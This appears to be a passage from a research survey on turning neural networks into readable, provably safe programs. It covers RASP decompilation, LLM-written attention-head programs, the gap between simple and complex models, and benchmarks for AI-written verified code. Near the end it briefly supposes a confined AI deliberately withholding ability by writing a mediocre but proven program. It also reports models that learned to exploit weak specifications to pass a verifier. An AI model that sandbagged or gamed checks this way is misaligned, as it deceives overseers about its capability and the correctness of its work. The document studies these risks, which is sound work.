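Michaud and colleagues suggested several extensions, including other kinds of network, decimal numbers, larger networks and automatic proofs. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) took up the first two in *Weights to Code*. They designed a new type of transformer whose parts are easy to convert into code, and used MIPS as the baseline. They report similar results on the discrete tasks that both methods can attempt. Their programs can also handle continuous values, which addresses one of the two causes of failure that Michaud and colleagues identified. *Weights to Code* changes the network to make extraction easier, whereas *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms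 by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a way to extract simple programs from transformers trained on single synthetic tasks.

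## Extracting programs from transformers and larger models

MIPS worked only on tiny recurrent networks. Language models are harder to turn into code, both because they are larger and because they are transformers, which lack the small memory that MIPS relabels as a program's variables. A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for every position in its input, and each position can use information from all the earlier ones.

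Around 1990, researchers began extracting automata, machines that move between a fixed list of states, from recurrent networks. They sorted the networks' memory states into clusters, and MIPS still relies on such clusters when a network's memory holds bits. Researchers needed a different kind of program for transformers.

### A language that matches a transformer layer

RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing, is a small programming language that Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced in 2021. Every variable in a RASP program is a list with one entry for each position in the input, and the programmer can't write a loop that steps through the positions. A program can compute new values in only two ways. Elementwise operations apply the same function at each position separately, as a transformer's MLP layers do. Select and aggregate, used together, move information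 between positions, as attention heads do.

Select gives each pair of positions a score α(i, s), which says how strongly position i should draw on position s. In the dialect of RASP closest to a real transformer, aggregate then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes a weighted average of some variable w:

v(i) = Σ a(i, s) × w(s), where a(i, s) = exp α(i, s) / Σ exp α(i, s′).

Both sums run over the positions up to i. An attention head performs the same calculation.

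Suppose a transformer must name the most frequent letter in a string of a's and b's, with a written as (1, 0) and b as (0, 1). If every pair of positions gets the same attention score, the last position in "aba" receives the average of the three letter vectors, (2/3, 1/3). These numbers are the shares of a and b, so the larger one gives the answer. The program has three lines and works for a string of any length, as long as the computer keeps enough digits to tell the shares apart.

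In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Several groups then trained networks to recover the programs from the compiled transformers. Recovering a program from an ordinarily trained transformer is harder, because nobody knows beforehand whether it contains a short program.

### Decompiling trained transformers

The method in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (February 2026) works on transformers trained in the standard way and doesn't need the special architecture that *Weights to Code* uses.

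Its first step rewrites the entire transformer as a RASP program. At the start, the activations at each position are the sum of a part e that encodes the token and a part p that encodes the position. An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying their activations together with a matrix M of weights, so the score splits into four:

(e + p)ᵀM(e′ + p′) = eᵀMe′ + eᵀMp′ + pᵀMe′ + pᵀMp′.

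The program gets one select line for each of the four terms, and separate variables for the tokens and the positions that the head gathers. The next layer treats those variables in the same way, and the process repeats up to the output. The researchers proved that the resulting program gives exactly the same outputs as the transformer, under one assumption. Transformers rescale the activations at each position according to how spread out they are, and the proof assumes that multiplying by a fixed constant would have the same effect.

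This program is exact but far too long to read. With four heads, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and each head needs a line for every pair of variables. A one-layer transformer that finds the most frequent letter becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer one becomes a program of 16,201,616. By the same formula, the smallest GPT-2 model, which has twelve layers of twelve heads, would need more than 10³² lines.

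The second step shortens the program. Software attaches an adjustable gate to each connection and trains the gates so that as many as possible close while the outputs stay similar to the transformer's. It starts with whole groups of lines, so it never has to write out the full program. Then it tries to replace the remaining lines with entries from a library of simple operations, such as "attend to the previous position", and keeps a replacement only if the outputs still match. The 56-line program and the 16-million-line program both shrank to the three lines described above.

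The researchers count a decompilation as successful if the program gives the same answers as the transformer on at least 90% of random test inputs. Their transformers have one to four layers. Assuming the standard GPT-2 layout, the largest has about three million weights, more than three thousand times as many as the largest network MIPS handled.

### When a short program comes out

The researchers tested the method on 28 tasks. Eleven were small algorithms such as sorting, copying and counting. In the other 17, the transformer had to predict which symbols could come next in a formal language, which is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as properly matched brackets. The method found a short program for eight of the algorithms and nine of the languages.

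One of these programs handles brackets nested at most four deep. It computes the share of opening and closing brackets so far and allows another opening bracket only if fewer than four are still open. The method also succeeded at depths of two and twelve but failed at a depth of three.

Whether extraction succeeds depends heavily on whether the transformer still works on inputs longer than those it was trained on. The researchers trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on up to 150. The results fit well with an earlier theoretical conjecture that a transformer will work on longer inputs if a short RASP program exists for the task. The researchers extracted no program for three algorithmic tasks, the same three on which no transformer worked on longer inputs. One of these is binary addition, the task of MIPS's verified adder, where the best transformer got only half of the sums right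 even at the lengths it was trained on.

This pattern is partly a product of the test, which requires the program to match the transformer on inputs of up to 150 tokens. A transformer that breaks down on long inputs is hard to imitate with a simple program. The researchers therefore took six transformers that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens but poor beyond that, and required a match only on the shorter inputs. Three could then be simplified, but the other three still couldn't, so a transformer can be almost perfect on the tested inputs without containing a short program that this method can find.

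Whether a program can be extracted also depends on chance in training. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks that had yielded a program, the researchers trained ten transformers of the same design from different random starting weights. They extracted programs from 56 of the 80 models, including all ten trained on sorting but only one of the ten trained on counting.

Short programs aren't always simple. The program for sorting has few lines, but one of them contains a table of scores for every pair of the 150 possible numbers. Another line applies a learned function that matched nothing in the library, and the researchers worked out what it does by looking at twelve sample inputs. The proof about the first step also doesn't carry over to the final program, because the second step checks its cuts only on samples. Since the final program may disagree with its transformer on one input in ten,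 it can't certify the transformer.

That matters less if the program replaces the transformer, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. A more serious limit on their plan is that only some kinds of network may yield a program. The researchers doubt that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied, though it may contain such programs for particular tasks. They haven't yet tried the method on a language model.

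### Python programs for attention heads

In June 2026, Hayes, Li and Andreas applied a less exact method to real language models in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They tried to replace individual attention heads with Python programs. For each head, they recorded how it spread its attention over sentences from a collection of simple stories. They gave a summary to Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, and asked it for a Python function that takes a sentence and predicts the head's pattern. Software scored the function, showed Claude the function's best and worst predictions, and asked for one revision. This produced 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models, for about $150.

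The score is the overlap between the real pattern A and the predicted pattern B:

overlap = Σ min(A, B) / Σ max(A, B).

If a head puts 80% of its attention on one word and 20% on another, and the program puts all of it on the first, the overlap is 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%. In general, if a program puts a share m of the attention on the wrong words, the overlap is (1 − m) / (1 + m).

The researchers then searched the whole library for the program that best fitted each head. The mean overlap was 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, which has about three billion weights. An appendix gives lower figures of 61% for GPT-2 small and 67% for TinyLlama. An overlap of 79% means that roughly 12% of the attention goes to the wrong place. The programs fitted the heads of BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, much worse.

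The best program for a head was almost never the one Claude had written for it. In TinyLlama, this was true of 99.9% of heads. Many heads in GPT-2 attend mainly to the first token regardless of the sentence, so one generic program fits a lot of them. This weakens the case that the library describes what each head does.

Hayes and colleagues also replaced heads in the models with the programs, starting with the heads that the programs fit best. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, by as little as 16% on average. The test text came from the same collection of stories they had used to write the programs. When they used programs of the wrong type as a control, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads.

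They also report that scores on six multiple-choice tests held up until they had replaced 30–40% of the heads, and conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. Their own comparison with deletion makes this doubtful. Deleting heads from GPT-2 did about as little damage to the scores as replacing them with programs, until roughly half were gone. For TinyLlama the same was true up to about a third. The models apparently don't need those heads for these tests, so the scores can't show whether a program has captured what a head does. Each score is also based on only 200 questions, so it can be off by about seven points through chance alone. The evidence is stronger for Llama-3B, where programs did better than deletion on perplexity at every replacement level the researchers tried.

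Even a perfect set of programs would leave most of the model in place. A program determines only which tokens an attention head attends to. Learned weights still determine what the head copies from those tokens, and the MLP layers are unchanged. Based on Llama-3B's published dimensions, the weights that set the attention patterns are about 11% of the total. Claude could also use spaCy, a language-processing library whose grammatical parser is itself a neural network, so a program that relies on the parser replaces one neural network with another.

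### Asking language models to read the weights

By late 2026 researchers were giving neural network weights directly to language models. MIT researchers had reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could write the weights of a small game-playing network in a single reply, without training the network. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in November and then tried to turn such a network back into code.

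The network plays a simplified version of Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra each translated it into Python in a few minutes. They could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The programs show that the network tracks which way the ball is moving, predicts the column where it will land and moves the paddle there, ignoring the bricks.

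Two models also decompiled weaker networks that other language models had written, including one that scored 1 point. The extracted programs reproduced the networks' flaws as well, so extraction alone doesn't correct a network's mistakes.

The match was perfect because the network had been a program from the start. Astra devised a strategy and encoded it in a few large weights that act as on/off switches, much as Tracr compiles RASP. Ordinary training instead leaves nearly all weights at small non-zero values. Astra's approach also seems to need a task that can be written as a program. When Goworek and colleagues asked it to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, the network got about 50% right, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same shape.

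They also trained networks on three games of their own and asked Astra, with no tools this time, what each network did. One game was Whac-A-Mole. In all three attempts Astra found the nine holes and named the game, but it described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to hit it with a separate action. A program written from Astra's description would move the player to the moles without hitting them. The work was a three-day sprint with few runs per test, so the exact rates could easily change.

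*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a similar limit in image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude Opus 5.5 received every weight as text and had no tools. It correctly identified the networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. But it also answered CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on pictures of fast food, and it mistook a satellite-image network that was 99.57% accurate for a classifier of animal photos.

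Ahmed also renumbered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network so that the vehicles had different numbers. Claude still identified which outputs belonged together, but every pair of classes it named was wrong because it relied on the usual order of the labels. Ahmed found no sign that it followed the computation through the middle layers. Most of these results come from single runs, and a model with Python could multiply the matrices instead of reading them, as the two decompilers did with the Breakout network.

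Training a language model specifically to follow weights helps, but so far on a much smaller scale. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a model that learned to simulate a one-layer transformer with activations of only eight numbers. It couldn't learn to process a whole MLP block in one pass because it found a shortcut that didn't use the weights, so the researchers had to split the calculation into five passes and use ordinary code for the steps in between. The result is a prediction of the small network's output, not a program.

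### Using a small network as a stand-in

If a large model and a small one solve a task in the same way, researchers could study the small one and apply what they find to the large one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to detect this without identifying the shared algorithm. They make variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect the task, then check whether a model's activations are more like those of its own variants than like those of the other model. If the two similarities are about equal, the score is close to 1 and the models probably work the same way.

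They tested this on hand-built transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for the task and made 100 variants of each. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm, and almost zero between those that sort the numbers and those that count them.

They also compared published language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Scores averaged 0.73 or more within the GPT-2 family and within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between them. Pythia's 160-million-weight model appears to handle these sentences the same way as its 2.8-billion-weight model, which agrees with earlier studies of the models' internals.

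This could make interpretability take much less work, but it helps little with certification. A similarity score comes from 200 sampled sentences, and a proof about code extracted from the small model wouldn't apply to the large one. Sun and Toneva also cite a 2025 result that one network can fit several algorithms, so a program that matches a network's answers may not be the one the network uses.

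### How far extraction has got

The table compares the main results. The sizes are for the largest network of each kind.

| System | Network | Task | What researchers extracted | How closely it matches | Formal proof about the extracted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPS (2024) | Recurrent, about 900 weights | 62 small tasks on lists | Whole Python programs | Correct in tests on 32 tasks | For binary addition only, on ten-bit numbers |
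| RASP decompilation (2026) | Transformer, about 3 million weights | 28 algorithms and formal languages | Whole RASP programs, often a few lines | Same answers on at least 90% of test inputs, for 17 tasks | None |
| Attention-head programs (2026) | Llama-3B, about 3 billion weights | Predicting text | Python for attention patterns, not for the rest of the model | 79% mean overlap with the real patterns | None |
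| Decompiled Breakout network (2026) | 20,486 weights, written by GPT-6 Astra | One simple game | Whole Python program | Same move in all 49,189 states tested | None |

The last column is nearly empty because the only machine-checked proof is still the one for MIPS's adder, even though the networks have grown by a factor of more than three million. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes formal work on networks themselves, including the accuracy bounds of Gross and colleagues and a method by Hadad and colleagues that uses verification tools to find a part of a network that provably agrees with the whole over a region of inputs. Both methods work only on small models, and neither produces a program to deploy.

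Some of the gaps look easy to fill. Sorting and finding the most frequent letter both have agreed specifications, and a proof for the second would take a few lines. The researchers compared their programs with the networks rather than with a specification because they were trying to find out how networks work. The gap in the row with the largest network is harder to fill, because nobody has a specification for what an attention head in Llama-3B should do.

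## Whether extracted code can match the network's performance

A developer would deploy a program extracted from a large model, even one with a proof about it, only if it performed about as well as the network. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance because they think a network has no special advantage once training is over.

Whether extracted code can match the network's performance depends on whether a good program exists that isn't just a copy of the weights, and on how large and slow it would be. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that learned translators, image generators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code. For those tasks, they are predicting that good programs exist that nobody has seen yet.

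### How long the program would have to be

A language model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up a terabyte, which would be 25 billion lines of program text at 40 characters a line. Much of that information is probably redundant, but a program can't be shorter than the part that is both incompressible and needed for the job.

Some lists can't be compressed, because there are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, too few to print all 2ⁿ lists of n bits. A directory of random ten-digit phone numbers for 100 million people takes about 33 bits per number, or about 415 megabytes in total. For nearly all such directories, no program much shorter than that can print the list. If a network had memorised one of these incompressible directories, any replacement that answered the same questions would also need about 415 megabytes.

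In his 2023 talk, Tegmark predicted that the vast majority of the trillion or so parameters in a large language model store facts, and only a small part store algorithms. Developers could then move the facts into a database and prove things about the algorithms alone.

If he is right, the terabyte matters much less, because one proof can cover every possible database. Suppose a program looks up an answer in a table and returns it only if the entry has no "restricted" mark. A few lines can prove that the program never returns a restricted entry, whatever the table contains, and the proof is the same length for a kilobyte as for a terabyte. Some properties depend on the contents, such as whether any dose in a drug table exceeds a limit. A computer then has to check every entry, but it needs only one pass, which takes about an hour for a terabyte at 300 megabytes a second.

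Tegmark offered little evidence for the split. His group had found a map of the world inside Llama 2, one of Meta's language models, along with a representation of which sentences the model treats as true. These findings show that the model contains facts, but not what share of the weights the facts occupy or whether anyone could remove them without damaging the rest.

The split between facts and procedure is also less clean than the phone directory suggests. To recognise a dog from behind, a vision network may need thousands of weak visual cues, each of which shifts the answer slightly, and the program has to weigh them together for every image. These cues are probably neither a list of facts nor a short procedure. Putting them in a database wouldn't shorten the proof much, because the answer depends on how they combine. Nanda's picture of models as some clean structure with a long tail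 of special cases fits this better than Tegmark's does.

Tegmark could still be right that most of the weights hold plain facts. But if 95% of the weights in a trillion-weight model did, the remaining 50 billion would be more than 50 million times as many as in the largest network from which MIPS recovered a program.

### Predictions from tables

Statisticians have long disputed whether simple programs can compete with complex models. The dispute mostly concerns data in tables, where each row might be a patient or a loan and the task is to predict one column from the others. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods."

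Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has long disputed this. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), she argued that courts and hospitals should use models people can read instead of trying to explain ones they can't. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why this need not reduce accuracy. Most tabular data is noisy. If 70% of patients with identical records recover, no model can be right about more than 70% of them, and a one-line rule that predicts they all recover does just as well. Noise also leaves many different models about equally good, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Rudin argues that when this set of good models is large, it is likely to contain simple ones.

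Her own experience is consistent with this. Starting in 2007, her team tried to predict manhole fires in New York from records that went back to the 1880s, and complex methods did no better than a weighted sum of the inputs. Engineers could read the simple model and point out problems in the data, which improved the predictions.

Rudin counts more models as simple than Breiman did. She includes well-optimised decision trees and sums of curves, whereas he seems to have been thinking mainly of linear formulas and the cruder trees of the 1980s. But she limits her claim, granting that enormous networks perform best on images and language, where the input nearly always determines the answer. So one of the best-known advocates of simple models makes an exception for the systems that Tegmark and Omohundro most want to replace.

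Older tests mostly support her view. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which readable models were only slightly less accurate.

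A larger and more careful test is less kind to readable models. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets that researchers had used and kept only 51 as realistic. They rank methods by Elo score, as chess players do, with an untuned random forest at 1,000. A 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. *TabAbax* (2026), a model developer's technical report, includes a copy of the leaderboard from October 2026:

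| Method | Can people read it? | Elo | Average gap to the best method on each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained foundation model | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, a sum of many decision trees | No | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine, a sum of curves | Yes | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest, untuned | No | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 33.8% |

(LightGBM, the boosting machine and the linear model all had the benefit of tuning and of averaging several versions.)

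The explainable boosting machine is the interesting one for provable safety. In its basic form it gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k).

Each input affects only one term, so if the inputs can vary independently, the highest possible score is exactly the sum of the highest points of the curves. With 20 inputs and 256 steps per curve, a computer can find it by checking 5,120 values instead of about 10⁴⁸ combinations of inputs. The result has none of the looseness that makes bounds on networks useless. Versions that add terms for pairs of inputs are harder to bound exactly. LightGBM's output is also ordinary code, but many of its trees use the same inputs, so the number of cases a proof must cover multiplies again.

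Based on the Elo scores, LightGBM should beat the boosting machine in 71% of comparisons. But the boosting machine's average gap to the best method is only 3.5 points wider than LightGBM's, and it was slightly ahead of LightGBM without tuning. Rudin's view therefore holds up fairly well against the older complex methods.

It holds up much less well against foundation models, which are neural networks that developers pretrain on many tables. Kumo-Tabular should beat the boosting machine in about 98% of comparisons. In July 2025, Rudin wrote that complex networks hadn't made a dent in many noisy problems "because they can't". That is now hard to defend for typical tables of 500 to 250,000 rows, though it may still be true of the noisiest ones. Anyone could train a sum of curves to imitate a foundation model's predictions on a particular table, but it would still have the limits of a sum of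 curves.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several methods on seven tables, with 1 as a perfect score. On one table, a decision tree scored 0.787 and XGBoost, a method similar to LightGBM, scored 0.815. On another, the tree scored 0.448 and XGBoost 0.638. A developer can't easily tell in advance whether the gap will be small or large. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 tables and found a fairly stable ranking for predicting numbers. For predicting categories, the best method varied from table to table, and the tables' measurable features didn't predict which method would do best.

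### Programs that act

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error to choose actions, and the resulting rule for choosing them is called a policy. Researchers can turn a policy into a small program by recording what the network does in many situations and fitting the program to the records. But the program makes slightly different moves and soon reaches situations that the network never reached. A better method, called DAgger, runs the program, records what the network would have done in each situation the program reached, and fits the program again.

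In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published a version of this for decision trees, called VIPER, which gives more weight to situations where a wrong move does more harm. They reported trees that performed as well as the original networks. They also proved that one tree never loses a toy game based on Pong, that another, for a variant of Atari Pong, is robust to small changes in its input, and that a third is stable when balancing a pole on a cart. The toy Pong result comes close to a certificate because it covers the whole game.

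Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, tried distillation far more widely, fitting about 40,000 small policies, including linear formulas, decision trees and tiny networks, to imitate larger networks. Some are very short. One, for getting an underpowered car out of a valley, computes three linear formulas from the car's position and speed and picks the action whose formula gives the largest value.

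On classic control problems, such as balancing a pole, the small policies almost always matched the networks. On simulated robots and Atari games, they did not match them on average, even with the best fitting method. Some solved Pong, where 20 numbers describe the state of the game, and a task with a running robot, where 17 do. None solved Seaquest, a submarine game described by 180 numbers, with 18 possible actions. For Atari games, "solving" meant reaching the human score or the original network's, whichever was lower.

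The failure on Seaquest may be partly due to a limited search. The researchers fitted about 35,000 policies for classic control but only 400 for Atari, and no tree had more than 128 nodes. Still, the number of values needed to describe the situation was by far the best predictor of how long a good small policy took to choose an action. More readable policies didn't always perform worse. In Pong, only policies that were at least somewhat simple solved the game, perhaps because simple policies generalise better.

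Even the successful Atari programs received a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, so they did not have to detect objects from pixels, as the usual Atari networks do.

Kohler and colleagues also measured how long it takes to prove properties of policies, for example, that a lunar lander close to the ground never pushes itself downwards. They checked 500 random properties for each task on the tiny networks, but not on the trees, which need different software. Smaller networks were exponentially faster to verify. Most random properties are unimportant, though, and the researchers say that designing a set that covers all the risks is an open problem.

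*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes a method that distils a network into a decision tree and then removes branches step by step, so that people can compare successive trees and see how each cut relates to performance.

### Programs found by search

On some problems, code has beaten every earlier method. In December 2023, Google DeepMind published FunSearch, in which a language model proposes programs, software scores them, and the best go back to the model as examples to improve on. One program it found builds a set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496, in an eight-dimensional grid with three positions along each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line, counting lines that wrap around the edges.

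In May 2025 a successor, AlphaEvolve, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. It also wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. DeepMind says the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average, that it did better than a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, and that engineers could read and debug it. On this account, which comes from the company itself, Google chose code over a network partly because the code performed better.

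The language model wrote these programs; they weren't extracted from the weights of a network that already did the task. The search worked because a computer could score every attempt automatically, so it doesn't help with tasks that nobody knows how to score. The programs support Tegmark and Omohundro's view that good short programs sometimes exist where people haven't found them, but the language model that wrote them remains as opaque as before.

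### Language

Nobody has a program that writes as well as a language model, so we can only estimate indirectly how much performance would be lost by replacing one. The best available measurement comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections for a person to trace.

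They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a quoted piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance. The part that remained was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. For the quotation marks, it consisted of two neurons and one attention head, joined by nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, the other registers which kind it is, and the head copies the kind to the end of the text, a procedure that a programmer could write in a few lines of code.

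Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and they found that the model did make mistakes on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar capability. An ordinary program that counts brackets doesn't have this problem, so code would outperform the network on this one task.

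Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach the capabilities of the best systems, and hope instead to scale them to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, so that researchers can study them. Even that is some way off, because they haven't yet managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable.

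A weight-sparse transformer is still a network, so these figures don't directly measure how efficient extracted code would be. The researchers also expect to make sparse training more efficient. But the result is evidence against one step in Tegmark and Omohundro's argument, the claim that conventional parallel software can run about as efficiently as a network on the same chips. Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers. Readable programs tend to have only a few, irregular connections, and such computations lose much of that speed.

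*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) strengthens the case that sparsity makes models readable. It reports that many of the weights left in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The evidence from dense models is less encouraging, since replacing even a quarter of their attention heads with Python made text prediction worse. Gao and colleagues allow that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", in which case the algorithmic part may be larger than Tegmark suggests.

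### What a developer would give up

Code matches neural networks when a few numbers describe the whole situation and the rules are precise, as in adding, scheduling or balancing a pole. On ordinary tabular data, it comes fairly close to every model except the newest foundation models. It hasn't matched networks in perception or open-ended language. The maker of a simple industrial controller could probably switch to verified code and lose little performance, but a chatbot company that switched would no longer have a comparable product.

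Many systems, such as self-driving cars, have to recognise what is around them and also decide what to do. In a car, code could make the driving decisions while a network turned the camera images into a list of objects, like the list that the Atari programs received. The proof would then cover what the car does for any given list, but the car could still hit a pedestrian whom the network left out of the list.

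Tegmark and Omohundro write that provably safe infrastructure would be worth considerable inconvenience and possibly great expense, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. Those sums are what safety might be worth to everyone, but a developer that switches to weaker code bears the loss alone, and its customers can go to a competitor that still sells the network.

Their plan therefore depends on regulation as well as proofs. Tegmark has said that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. Under such a law, verified code would only have to outperform the other systems the law allowed, not match the best network.

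## AI systems that write verified code directly

MIPS and its successors extract a program from a network by studying its weights and activations. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggested having a capable model write what it has learned as a program, along with a proof that the program meets a specification. A small checker then verifies the proof. Nobody has to understand the model, so this approach doesn't depend on progress in interpretability.

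Tegmark has preferred this route since 2025. In his talk that November, he proposed that developers, instead of deploying their most powerful networks, use them to discover algorithms and write verified software. He said that if Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to code up his method and then verify the code, rather than put him on board to steer.

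### How much a network could write down

The plan depends on how much of its knowledge a network can put into code. Tegmark noted that cats can't code at all, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know in Python or another language. He conjectures that this fraction grows with intelligence, so that systems approaching superintelligence will be very good at analysing what they know and exporting it as verified code. He didn't propose a way to test this. He seems to still regard the export as an open problem, since he called it the "ultimate interpretability challenge" in a lecture abstract of September 2026.

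Human experience supports only part of the conjecture. People are good at writing programs for what they learned as explicit rules or worked out step by step, such as arithmetic, navigation and tax law. But hardly anyone can write down how they recognise a friend's face, and cleverer people don't seem to be much better at it. Bengio's rocket is a favourable example because trajectories can be calculated from explicit rules. Much of what a network learns in training may be more like recognising faces.

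Even if later networks can export a larger fraction of their knowledge to code, the amount left in the weights could also grow. Suppose one network has 100 units of useful knowledge and can export 10% of it, and a later one has 1,000 units and can export half. The knowledge left in the weights grows from 90 units to 500. A company that wants to use those 500 units still has to deploy the network.

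When Tegmark and Omohundro made their proposal in 2023, one worry was that a network might have to be an AGI before it could export its own knowledge. Developers would then have to build and run the dangerous system before they had the tool that was supposed to make it safe. The proof checker makes this less of a problem because its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Developers could confine the system and release only code that comes with a valid proof. But the system could deliberately withhold some of its ability by writing a mediocre program with a valid proof, and nobody would know it could have done better without looking at its weights.

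### From a specification to a verified program

AI systems are already fairly good at the separate step of turning a specification into a verified program, which Tegmark calls vericoding. A person supplies a formal specification, the model writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a proof checker decides whether the proof is valid. In "vibe coding", by contrast, someone describes a program in plain English and accepts what the AI writes.

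Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, use binary addition as an example, the same task as MIPS's verified adder. Tegmark is the paper's last author. The inputs v and w are lists of bits with the lowest bit first, and the value of a list is

value(v) = v₁ + 2v₂ + 4v₃ + 8v₄ + …

If v and w contain only zeros and ones, the output must also contain only zeros and ones, and it must satisfy

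value(add(v, w)) = value(v) + value(w).

A program that always returns an empty list fails this specification, because an empty list has the value 0. MIPS's adder would fail too, because it drops the last carry. The specification also covers lists of every length, not only those with ten bits.

The model receives the specification with gaps where the program and the proof should go. After the model fills them, software scans the result for known ways of cheating, such as Lean's keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof, and then the checker runs. If the checker rejects the file, the model receives the error messages and tries again. It has five attempts on most tasks and ten on a harder set about large numbers, which includes the adder. It may change the program between attempts to make the proof easier, which someone verifying an existing program usually can't do.

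### Benchmark results

The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, about half of them new or newly translated. Bursuc and colleagues discarded specifications that didn't compile or failed quality checks, and tested off-the-shelf language models on the remaining 10,868.

| Language | Specifications | Kept for the experiments | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 2,334 | 82% |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 2,334 | 2,166 | 44% |
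| Lean | 7,141 | 6,368 | 27% |

The three rates come from different sets of problems. Almost two-thirds of the Lean problems belong to a collection that has no Dafny or Rust version, and some of those require several functions that work together. Dafny and Verus also pass routine reasoning to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model usually has to supply more of the steps. But according to the Lean project, whose creator Leonardo de Moura had earlier built a leading solver, minor edits to a program could break the solver's proof, which made such proofs too brittle for verifying whole programs.

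Adding a plain-English description to the specification didn't significantly change the results. Proving existing Dafny programs correct is easier than vericoding, and the success rate on that task rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. But most of the benchmark's tasks call for a single function, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI can verify a large program.

In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (May 2026), Sosso, Arora and Spitters reported much better results in Lean. They gave Claude Code the 161 problems in CLEVER, one of the sources for the vericoding benchmark. Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems, and 87.5% of its implementations came with a proof that they met a correct reference specification. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier 27%, because the mix of problems is different and Claude Code works as an agent.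 They do suggest that the models and the five-attempt limit were a large part of the reason for the low Lean score.

Weaker models can make smaller gains. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis supervised by Tegmark, Tan (2026) trained open-source models by rewarding them when the Dafny verifier accepted their programs. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications. On a cleaned-up set of tasks, a later version of the training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

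Tan also left a model unchanged and improved the search around it. Software split each Lean problem into smaller goals, passed the checker's error messages back to the model and stopped attempts that were making no progress. This raised the success rate on a pilot set from 46.2% to 69.2%. On a larger collection, part of the same method solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved problems.

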